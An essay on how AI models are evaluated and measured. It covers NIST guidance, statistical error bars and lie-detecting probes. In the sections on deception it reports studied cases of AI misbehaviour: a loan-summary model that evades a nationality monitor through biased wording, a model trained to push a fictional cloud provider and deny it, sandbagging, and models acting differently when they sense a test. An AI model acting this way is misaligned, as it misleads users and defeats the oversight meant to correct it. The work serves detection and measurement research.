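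Much of this work comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates leading models in partnership with American AI companies. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, has lost two directors since April and has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that in September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its documents carry the old name.

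Guidance still appears. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a new draft for comment on 24 November. "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system. The main publications and programmes are these:

| Name | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 700-2 | Results of the ARIA pilot, which tested three chatbot tasks | Published November 2025 |
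| AI 800-2 | How to run automated benchmarks | Draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for benchmark results | Published February 2026 |
| AITE | Tests on data that developers have not seen | Launched by July 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | "TEVV-Athlon", a method for designing an assessment | Draft, August 2026; comments closed 6 October |
| SP 2400-801 | How to measure uplift | Draft, November 2026; comments open until 22 February |

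NIST may have finished AI 800-2 since the comment period closed on 31 March. But *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from government bodies in ten jurisdictions through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still links to the January draft. Anyone who cites AI 800-2 as evidence of good practice should check which version they have.

### Unclear constructs

CAISI has published a list of open questions in AI measurement that also identifies faults in AI evaluation. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. In their example, a developer claims that a model is good at mathematical reasoning, but the benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule) measures only how often the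 model answers certain maths problems correctly. It could do so by reasoning, by recalling similar problems from its training data, or by doing both. The concept a test is meant to measure is its construct, and construct validity is how well the test measures it.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes AI 800-2, a draft in three parts. The first part covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, the second covers running the tests, and the third covers analysing and reporting the results. An evaluator should decide what the evaluation is for before choosing a benchmark, because a team that starts from a popular benchmark may never decide this.

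The International Network's guide builds on AI 800-2 and goes further on constructs. It recommends that evaluators define the construct operationally, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the construct's components separately. They should also record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts some later outcome. The guide warns that automatic scoring can distort the choice of construct, because evaluators tend to choose what a machine can score. Probes carry a similar risk, since a team may choose a property because it has labelled data for it.

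NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The method turns the objectives of an organisation that uses an AI system into an assessment made up of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts of interest. NIST designed the framework to suit everything from simple statistical models to AI agents, so an assessment could probably include a probe. But because the framework is so flexible, two organisations could follow it faithfully and build assessments of the same system whose results nobody can compare. This may not matter to an employer choosing a recruitment tool, but a market surveillance authority has to treat providers equally and would need a more rigid method.

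### Missing error bars

The CAISI post also criticizes the reporting of some benchmark results without error bars or any other statement of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) addresses a less obvious problem, which is that evaluators can get an error bar wrong by not deciding which quantity it describes. It distinguishes two quantities that evaluators usually report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. The best estimate of both may be 70%, but the uncertainties differ.

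To see why, let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so $p_i$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the benchmark has $n$ questions and the model attempts each one $k$ times. In the simplest case, the variances of the two estimates are

$$V_{\text{benchmark}}=\frac{W}{nk},\qquad V_{\text{generalized}}=\frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nk}$$

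$W$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ and reflects how inconsistently the model answers the same question. $B$ is the variance of $p_i$ across questions. Benchmark accuracy has no $B$ term because the questions are fixed, but generalized accuracy has one because another set of questions from the same population might have been easier or harder.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions, a model always gets 120 right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its accuracy is 70%, $W$ is 0.05 and $B$ is 0.16. With one attempt per question, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 3.2 for generalized accuracy. Ten attempts per question reduce the error for benchmark accuracy to 0.5 points, but the error for generalized accuracy only to 2.9. More attempts can't bring the latter below 2.8, because repeating the same questions doesn't show how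 the model would do on others.

A common shortcut divides the standard deviation of all the scores by $\sqrt n$, which gives 3.2 points in the example with one attempt per question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that the shortcut is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. An evaluator who wants the narrower interval needs at least two attempts per question, because one is not enough to separate $W$ from $B$.

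The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy can determine whether one model counts as better than another. Suppose a second model scores 73% on the same 200 questions, with ten attempts each and similar standard errors. On this benchmark, the three-point gap is about four times its standard error of 0.7 points, so the second model is clearly better. For the wider population of questions, the gap's standard error is about 4.1 points if the two results are independent, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The results are not independent, because both models answered the same questions, and comparing them question by question would probably reduce this standard error. Still, NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A provider who writes "our model is more accurate" in a technical file should state which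 kind of accuracy it means.

### What a mixed model adds

The formulas above treat each model separately and assume nothing about how difficulty varies between questions. AI 800-3 compares this approach with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that is established in other fields but rare among AI evaluators. A simple GLMM for benchmark results would be

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly})=\sigma(\theta_m-d_i),\qquad d_i\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

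where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function that turns a linear probe's output into a score. Each language model has an ability $\theta_m$, and each question has a difficulty $d_i$. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on an easy question with $d=-1$ and a 27% chance on a hard one with $d=2$. The GLMM is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed unknowns but the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$. To get a model's generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages $\sigma(\theta_m-d)$ over that curve.

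Psychometricians have long used almost the same equation to score exams, which fits Perrier's expectation that measuring AI behaviour will resemble psychometrics. The equation gives narrower intervals because it uses the results of all the language models to estimate how hard each question is, and because the assumed curve adds information. But the curve may be wrong. It would fit the 200 questions above badly, because most of them were certain successes or certain failures. According to NIST, GLMMs rely on more assumptions than simple averages but also provide some ways to check them, and a failed check can expose a flaw in the benchmark.

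Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the different methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple average had the widest intervals, a method that used repeated attempts had narrower ones, and the GLMM had the narrowest.

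Chemistry questions had higher estimated difficulty for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. People and language models may find different questions difficult, or the labels may have been poor even for people. Either way, a model's success on questions labeled "expert-level" would be weak evidence of expert-level ability.

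A GLMM can also separate inconsistency on one question from differences between questions, the $W$ and $B$ of the example. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why this is useful. In "Penguins in a Table", models answer word problems about small tables of data, and in "Formal Fallacies" they judge whether arguments are valid. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on both, but on the penguin task they were more consistent on each question and varied more from question to question than on the fallacies task.

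Predictable and unpredictable failures are different problems for a regulator. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains the difference using AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. An agent that always fails on the same 30% of tasks can be kept away from them, but one that fails on a different 30% each time can't. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers want NIST to make reliability a separate objective instead of concentrating on capability. NIST's draft already notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. The criticism still seems fair, because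 safety cases often depend on rare failures.

AI 800-3's interval for generalized accuracy depends on an assumption that is hard to test, because "questions similar to those in the benchmark" is a loose description of a population, and benchmark writers seldom draw their questions from it at random. Neither interval in AI 800-3 covers the effect of rewording the prompt unless the evaluator varies the wording. AI 800-2 warns that prompt format can introduce random or systematic variation that the statistical analysis misses. Wrong answer keys are another problem. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that made agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. After the researchers removed the faulty items, the agents' predictability scores improved in almost every case.

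NIST reached all 22 models in the demonstration through an API, the interface that developers offer to customers, so the method needs no access to activations. The distinction between a fixed test set and a wider population applies equally to the share of conversations that a probe flags, though a full uncertainty budget for a probe would include further sources of uncertainty.

### Results that don't carry over

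In their post, Keller and colleagues say that some evaluators generalise beyond their tests without justification. They also ask how well tests before release predict a system's performance and risks afterwards, but leave the question open. The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot gives some idea of the problem. In it, NIST (2025) tested chatbot applications in three ways. In model testing, a chatbot answered a prepared list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it more or less as they would in ordinary life. The tasks were to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan a meal around dietary restrictions, and plan a trip.

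Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues, and the testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. These are three of its example results for "validity and reliability":

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
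| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other (the columns in its table, the rows here) because each performs a different task. Comparing the three kinds of test within one application is more useful. The meal planner did much worse on the prepared prompts than with real users, while the TV chatbot did worse with real users. Results on prepared prompts can therefore be better or worse than results with real users, so an assessor couldn't correct for the difference by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

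Each overall score is the highest of the three test scores. An average would have given the meal planner 4.2 instead of 6.3. Taking the highest is cautious and defensible, but it shows how much a single figure can depend on a rule for combining results that has nothing to do with the system. NIST also decided after testing which annotation and questionnaire items should count towards the construct, and plans to decide this at the design stage in future. It reports the scores to two decimal places without stating their uncertainty, and lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" as further work. A company with a new internal metric is unlikely to find this easy, since a national metrology institute found it hard in a pilot with three simple tasks.

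Results also fail to carry over when a model has seen the test questions during training. The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) addresses this by keeping its test data private. According to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data, and other organisations can supply data on which to test leading models. NIST tests every model on the same data with the same metrics and publishes the results. The first three tasks are in image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet cover deception or sabotage. But the arrangement would suit probes well, because a probe's maker can't choose the layer or threshold to fit data that somebody else holds.

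Keeping test questions secret does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. The International Network's guide warns that a model's behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and that such cues are unlikely to be present in real use. Evaluators should report when a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, but a model may also recognise a test without writing so.

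### Thin reporting

Readers need to know how evaluators got a result in order to judge it, but Keller and colleagues find that developers' and researchers' reports often lack enough detail. AI 800-2 recommends that evaluators share information about the evaluation, consider giving results for individual questions as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It also describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Its advice on uncertainty draws on NIST's Technical Note 1900, a general guide to evaluating and expressing measurement uncertainty, and is one of the few places where AI evaluation already uses metrology directly.

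The International Network gives the most concrete list of what evaluators should record, which includes full logs, the model version, the company that served the model, the version of the test code, the prompts and all the settings. These details matter because different companies can run nominally the same model with materially different capabilities. Outputs can also vary at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to remove random choice, for example because of how a provider's computers batch requests. Evaluators using a probe to read a model's activations would need to record the same details, and probably more.

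The guide also tells evaluators to tune their prompts and settings on one part of the data and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, 70 to 80% of the questions are for tuning and 20 to 30% are for evaluation, and nobody looks at the evaluation set until the tuning is over. The guide calls ignoring this separation "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" when evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability. Its glossary also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators fix their methods and draft the report before they start work on the model. For the recruitment company, that would mean choosing the probe's layer and threshold on one set of written reasons, recording both, and only then counting how many reasons the probe flags in another set.

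It is harder to tell from official guidance how common these faults are. The CAISI post describes them with words such as "many", "some" and "often", and gives no counts. The post is good evidence that experienced evaluators see the faults regularly, but an assessor would have to examine a particular benchmark result to determine whether it lacks a valid construct or a proper interval.

These weaknesses of output-based tests are sometimes a reason to look inside the model, but doing so addresses only some of them. A probe might detect that a model has recognised a test, which its outputs may not show. But measuring activations doesn't make a vague construct more precise, and probe results need error bars just as benchmark results do.

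### Where internal measurements stand

CAISI's list includes internal measurement, in a group of questions about new instruments. Keller and colleagues ask how and when information from "model reasoning and hidden activations" can give "more reliable measurements than system outputs alone". They add that the appropriate uses, limitations and best practices of such methods are not yet clear. Probes read hidden activations, but "model reasoning" seems to mean the chain of thought, which would not yield an internal metric.

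Neither a provider defending a probe nor an opponent of it should cite this as support, but the wording does suggest a sensible test: an internal metric should give a more reliable result than an evaluator could get from the same model's outputs. For the recruitment tool, the obvious comparison would be with a second language model that reads each application and the written reason and judges whether the reason is true. If that judge catches as many false reasons as the probe, with as few false alarms, the company has little need to use activations.

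NIST's *Metrology Center*, a public catalogue of metrics, also includes some for explanations. One of these, "infidelity", tests an explanation by changing the input. If an explanation of the recruitment tool's scores implies that each extra year of experience adds 2 points, adding three years to an application should raise the score by 6. If the score rises by only 4, the explanation is off by 2, and infidelity summarises such discrepancies over many changes. "Average sensitivity" and "maximum sensitivity" measure how much an explanation shifts when the input changes slightly. "Feature recall" requires a model whose workings are already known. If that model uses four inputs and the explanation identifies three of them, the recall is 0.75.

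Most of these metrics are used to assess statements about which inputs mattered, not the model's internals, and a tester can calculate infidelity without reading any activations. "Feature" here means an input such as years of experience, not an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. "Explanation correlation" is closer to an internal metric, because it can involve altering the model's weights to see whether the explanation changes as it should. Feature recall tests a method on a case where the right answer is known. Internal metrics could use the same principle, which researchers apply with model organisms.

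Inclusion in the catalogue carries little weight as evidence. NIST states that it is not an endorsement, a validation or a finding that a metric is suitable. Anyone can propose an entry by filling in a form that takes about half an hour, and the review is public. If a company describes its probe as "listed by NIST", an assessor should use the listing only to find the definition and references.

The International Network, which CAISI founded in November 2024, has more political reach. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which announced a first list of agreed practices in February, lists the EU, the UK, Japan and the US among the Network's members. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the July guide as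 the Network's first best-practice document. This shared guide could shape what the EU's AI Office and its counterparts elsewhere regard as competent testing. It refers readers to the Code of Practice's requirements for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

However, the guide covers only automated evaluations, mostly of capability, meaning how well a model can perform a task. It leaves out propensity evaluations, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as well as red teaming, expert assessments, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Most internal metrics relevant to safety concern propensities. The recruitment tool can almost certainly write a false reason, and the company wants to know how often it does. The ten members have not yet agreed on best practice for measuring such propensities even from outputs, so there is no official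 method against which to compare a probe.

Internal metrics may be useful sooner in capability tests. The guide warns that evaluators trying to draw out a model's full ability can seriously underestimate it. Sandbagging would make this worse, and so would a model behaving differently because it has noticed the test. The guide calls measuring test awareness that a model doesn't put into words "an open line of research". A probe is an obvious candidate, but researchers would have to define what counts as awareness in a model that has written nothing about it before they could judge whether the probe worked.

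## Defining what an internal measurement measures

Deception, like unspoken test awareness, needs a definition before anyone can measure it. Suppose two laboratories test the recruitment tool for deception. One counts every false reason the tool gives, while the other counts a false reason only if the model meant to mislead the employer. The first might report 2% and the second 0.1% without either having made a mistake. A better probe would not make the figures agree, because the laboratories are measuring different properties.

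### Why "deception" and "safety" are too vague

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve an outcome. They find it hard to say which transcripts qualify, and explain why using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically, and a language model's output often doesn't show whether the model is closer to the poker player or the opossum.

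One of their examples resembles the recruitment tool. A model summarised loan applications, and its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its bias or just learned to write this way as a reflex. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

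Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In a test called MASK, a model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the documents were secure, and added stage directions about its posture and voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept to that identity so firmly that they doubt it was lying. Laboratories that judge such cases differently will train their probes on different labels.

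"Safety" is even vaguer. Many studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) object that researchers often compare these rates without saying what they estimate. If an attack works 10% of the time on every prompt, a study that tries each prompt once will report about 10%, while one that tries each prompt 20 times and keeps the best result will report about 88%.

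A definition can be precise and still useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining an unsafe reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Every laboratory would get the same count, but the count wouldn't measure safety. Labels can also fail in less obvious ways. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited benchmarks that label pictured scenes safe or unsafe. On one benchmark, a rule that used only the image's size in pixels got 82.3% of the labels right, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. A probe trained on those labels might detect large pictures, and its makers could sincerely call its output a safety score.

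### What a usable definition contains

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a framework from the social sciences that separates a background concept (everything people mean by "deception") from a systematised concept (the one meaning a study has chosen), the instrument and the resulting measurements. For an internal metric, the definition also has to fix the probe's settings. For the recruitment tool, it would need at least these parts:

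| Part | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The written reason asserts something the model believes to be false | Laboratories treat mistakes and role-play differently |
| Model and version | One set of weights, with its system prompt | An update changes what the activations represent |
| Layers and tokens | Six stated layers, last token of the reason | Two readings of the same reply disagree |
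| Input population | Applications for office jobs in Spain in 2026 | A rate on easy cases stands in for the rate in use |
| Scale | Share of reasons that score above 0.9 | Somebody compares a share with an average score |

The third row can be complicated in practice. The simpler probes in *Telling FIBS* read one token, while the larger ones read every token of the final exchange. The paper often adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", sets the model's answer first to "Yes" and then to "No", and uses the difference between the two probe scores, which is not a probability. The definition should also include the question's wording, because changing it moved one small model's AUROC by as much as 0.33, although large models were much less sensitive.

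### A careful definition: the knowing falsehood

*Telling FIBS* avoids the word "deception" where it can and defines a knowing falsehood instead. Let $r$ be a model's final reply and $C$ everything that came before it, including the model's written reasoning. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for model $M$ if $r$ asserts at least one statement $s$ for which

$$\mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$$

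which means that $M$, in context $C$, believes $s$ to be false. The definition concerns belief, not fact. If the model believes that an applicant has no degree and writes that she has one, it has stated a knowing falsehood even if she does have a degree.

The difficult part is belief. *Telling FIBS* accepts any one of three grounds for saying that a model believes a statement:

1. Contextual evidence: the context clearly supports the statement. If an application lists eight years of experience, the model counts as believing in the eight years, and a reason that mentions "only two years" is a knowing falsehood.
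2. Neutral elicitation: the context puts pressure on the model to say the opposite, and the model makes the statement with high probability once researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible. The pressure might be a note that the manager has already chosen somebody.
3. Training-instilled belief: the model did well on training data that it could not have predicted well without taking the statement to be true. This covers common knowledge, as well as beliefs that researchers have deliberately trained into a model organism.

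A falsehood on the first ground is contextual, so a careful reader can find it in the transcript. Falsehoods on the other grounds are introspective, because the same words may be a lie from one model and honest from another. The FIBS training set consists of contextual falsehoods because their labels carry over from model to model.

Each ground can fail. On the first, a model that misread a long application would count as lying, because the evidence for the correct belief was there. This matters less for competent models. On the second, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions without pressure and kept those that the model answered identically ten times out of ten. Ten identical answers are strong evidence, but they are compatible at the 95% level with a model that gives that answer as little as 74% of the time. On the third, Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained to answer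 wrongly after a trigger phrase may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

Belief can also depend on who is asking. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. They suggest that the persona free users meet "believes" it has no hidden goal. The definition allows for this because it ties belief to a context, but an auditor who logged in as a free user would not have measured what business customers face.

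The definition deliberately leaves out intent and misleading truths. If the recruitment tool marks an applicant down for her nationality but cites a real gap in her employment as the reason, it has stated no falsehood. The loan summaries could also mislead even if every sentence were accurate. *Telling FIBS* says that its approach avoids many, but not all, of the problems that Smith and colleagues describe. The approach can still help with hidden intent, because an auditor can ask a direct question afterwards, and the model may then have to lie to keep the intent hidden. But a clean result supports the claim "few knowing falsehoods", not "no deception", and a technical file should use the narrower wording.

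### Quantities that exist only through a procedure

Metrologists have long worked with quantities that nobody can define apart from the test. To measure Rockwell hardness, a machine presses a ball or a diamond cone into a sample with a light load, then a heavy one, then the light one again, and records how much deeper the tip has gone. UL Prospector, a materials database, gives the arithmetic for plastics, which is 130 minus one point for every 0.002 mm. A tip that ends up 0.12 mm deeper gives

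$$130-\frac{0.12}{0.002}=70$$

The R scale uses a heavy load of 60 kg and a ball half an inch wide, while the M scale uses 100 kg and a quarter-inch ball. A sample's R and M numbers differ, and no fixed factor converts one to the other, as it would for pounds and kilograms. Valve Magazine's *Conversion of Hardness* explains that simple conversion works for fundamental properties such as density, but hardness is not a fundamental property.

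Low, Germak and Herrmann (2010) go further in *Traceability of Industrial Rockwell, Brinell, Vickers and Knoop Hardness Measurements*, stating that no independent method exists for checking a hardness value. They also class hardness as an ordinal quantity, so a sample at 60 is harder than one at 30 but not twice as hard. Manufacturers still accept or reject metal based on these numbers, because suppliers and customers follow the same procedure. A revision of the Rockwell C scale, described in NIST's *Hardness Standardization*, made the procedure stricter by replacing permitted ranges for the test settings with exact values.

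A quantity defined by the procedure used to measure it is called a method-defined measurand. A task group of CCQM (2019), the international committee for measurement in chemistry and biology, explains that results for such a measurand can be compared only with results from the same procedure. The committee accepts one only if there is international agreement on the method and a reference point that stays stable over time. The acidity scale, pH, meets these requirements, but measuring proteins in blood with antibody kits does not, because different kits respond to different forms of a protein and give different results. Probes from different laboratories currently seem more like the antibody kits than like pH.

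A probe score could easily become a method-defined measurand for one frozen model. Once someone publishes the probe's weights, the layers, the tokens and the follow-up question, anyone with access to the model can compute the score. A standard for many models is harder to write. A hardness tester presses the same ball into every sample, but a probe fitted to one model can't be used on another, which may have a different number of activations and in any case arranges its information differently. The standard would have to specify the training data, the relative depth of the layers and the fitting method, and let each laboratory build a new probe for each model.

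The drawback is that the number can be compared only with others from the same protocol. A better probe would measure a different quantity, so its results could not be compared with the old ones. The quantity also has to be named for what the protocol measures. The Kjeldahl method, for example, measures the nitrogen in food and multiplies it by an agreed factor to estimate protein. CCQM's task group recommends calling the measurand the amount of nitrogen. By the same reasoning, the company should report a "FIBS-recipe score" and argue separately that the score indicates false reasons. NIST's Technical Note 1297 similarly calls for a name that shows the quantity depends on a method, and for an uncertainty that covers how faithfully the laboratory followed that method.

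### Two scores for a whole model

Some researchers have gone beyond single replies and proposed scores for a whole model. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, compute a safety score without having the model write any replies. They feed it four kinds of conversation: benign ones (B), jailbreaks, which try to talk it into harmful replies (J), plain harmful requests (P), and the jailbreaks again with a fixed refusal in place of each reply (R). The calculation then runs as follows:

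1. Just before each reply, record the last token's activations in every layer, and average them within the lower, middle and upper layers. A conversation becomes a path through activation space. Rescale each path so that it runs from 0 to 1.
2. Find the few directions along which the benign activations vary most. At each point on a path, compute the residual $\rho$, the part of the activations that these directions don't account for.
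3. Compute the angle between the path's next step $\tau$ and the residual, from $\cos\theta=\tau\cdot\rho/(\lVert\tau\rVert\,\lVert\rho\rVert)$. An angle below 90° means that the conversation is moving away from benign territory.
4. Cut the paths into slices. In each slice, compare the angles for two kinds of conversation using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Call the result for slice $i$, averaged over the layer groups, $D_i$.

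The final score combines two ratios:

$$\text{score}=\frac12\cdot\frac{\sum_i D_i(J,B)}{\sum_i D_i(P,B)}+\frac12\cdot\frac{\min_i D_i(J,R)}{\max_i D_i(J,R)}$$

The first ratio is high if the model's activations separate jailbreaks from benign conversation roughly as clearly as they separate plain harmful requests from it. The second is high if jailbreaks stay distinct from refusals throughout the conversation.

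Lin and colleagues compared the score with the average result of 21 red-teaming protocols, using Kendall's $\tau$ (unrelated to the step above). It is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. For example, three of the paper's models, Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-2-13B, score 0.57, 0.59 and 1.08 by the formula, and their red-teaming results are 64.5, 79.4 and 75.4, respectively. Two pairs agree and one doesn't, so $\tau=(2-1)/3\approx0.33$. Across the full set of models, the paper reports strong and statistically significant agreement, at less than 1% of the cost of red-teaming.

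The evidence supports only a rough ranking, though the paper calls the result a "model-invariant scale". Llama-2-13B scores nearly twice as high as Qwen but does slightly worse in red-teaming. Equal weights don't give the two ratios equal influence, because the first can exceed 1 (it is 1.42 for Llama-2-13B) and the second can't. When Lin and colleagues swapped one set of jailbreaks for another, the rankings agreed with an average $\tau$ of 0.54, which means about 23% of pairs changed order, ignoring ties. The score looks more useful for following one model through training. When the researchers trained a model towards or away from safe replies, the separation between conversations changed along with the model's refusal rate, and often before it.

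Every objection that Chouldechova and colleagues raise also applies to the red-teaming average used as the reference, including the objection to assuming that safety means refusal. N-GLARE's fourth kind of conversation relies on the same assumption. Agreement with red-teaming therefore shows that the score is a substitute that uses fewer resources and has whatever faults red-teaming has.

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, need no labels or jailbreaks. They run 100 ordinary texts through a model, cut off at lengths from 20 to 150 tokens, and compute three numbers. The entropy floor is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, at the length where that average is lowest. The other two describe how widely the last layer's activations spread. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$ are the variances along the $K$ main directions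 of the activations, and $p_i$ is each one's share of the total, then

$$\text{participation ratio}=\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\frac{1}{K}\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

With four directions and variances of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the participation ratio is $16/(4\times10)=0.40$ and the effective rank is about 0.44. If all four variances were equal, both would be 1.

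It is less clear what these exactly defined numbers indicate. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the three numbers with three ability benchmarks on eight models. All nine correlations were negative, from about −0.32 to −0.75, and only one was statistically significant, even without correcting for the nine tests. The entropy floor also correlated with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but most of that correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for model size. These results don't show that the profile measures safety, and the researchers present it as a complement to benchmarks.

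The three numbers are hard to compare between architectures, even though all of them lie between 0 and 1. A participation ratio of 0.01 in a model with 4,000 directions and one of 0.02 in a model with 2,000 both correspond to 40 directions in effective use, so the models are alike if the number of directions matters but differ by a factor of two if the share does. Models also split text into tokens differently, so 20 tokens don't cover the same text in each. The models' rankings on the two measures of spread changed little across different texts, but taking the minimum effective rank instead of the maximum reversed their order. Chakraborty and colleagues advise comparing absolute values under a fixed protocol, which amounts to treating the values as method-defined.

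### Physical metrology or psychometrics?

Perrier assigns hardware to metrology and behaviour to psychometrics, which leaves open where an internal metric belongs. The case for metrology is that a laboratory can read activations directly as numbers, and that an agreed procedure can be useful without an agreed theory. Steelmakers, for example, could trade on Rockwell hardness without first settling what hardness is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and a fixed procedure addresses all three. With such a procedure, a court would also not need to hear arguments about whether a machine can have beliefs.

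Psychometricians would answer that the law concerns false reasons, not scores, and that the hibiscus test is perfectly standardised. *Position* (2025) reverses the order, so that researchers define the concept first and then build an instrument that matches the definition. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that would show a match. For the recruitment tool's probe, content validity would require test cases that cover both introspective and contextual falsehoods. Criterion validity would require its scores to correlate with investigators' independent findings that a reason was knowingly false. The scores should also correlate with those of other lie detectors but not with measures of unrelated properties such as tone, which the probe would be measuring if it fired on any harshly worded reason.

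The two traditions differ in how they treat a disagreement between a probe and its labels. One model organism in *Telling FIBS* underwent training meant to give it a hidden goal of doing badly at maths, but the probe could hardly tell its supposedly false denials from honest ones (an AUROC of 0.63). *Telling FIBS* argues that the probe was right, because the training may not have made the model believe it had the goal. The paper cites other tests, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when an example of the hidden behaviour was put into the context. If the score were method-defined, the disagreement would need no explanation, since the score is whatever the procedure gives. On the psychometric view, either the probe or the label is wrong, and finding out which requires evidence that doesn't come from the probe.

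The psychometric view is the better guide to a regulator's first decision, which is whether a limit is justified. A 1% limit on flagged reasons is hard to justify unless the flags are related to false reasons, and agreement between laboratories cannot show that they are. For enforcement, however, the rule would do better to name the probe procedure, as a specification for steel names the Rockwell scale. Smith and colleagues warn that a language model's beliefs may in the worst case be underdetermined, meaning that no fact settles what the model believes, so a limit on "knowing falsehoods" would invite a dispute over every flagged reason.

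## Whether internal measurements predict unsafe behaviour

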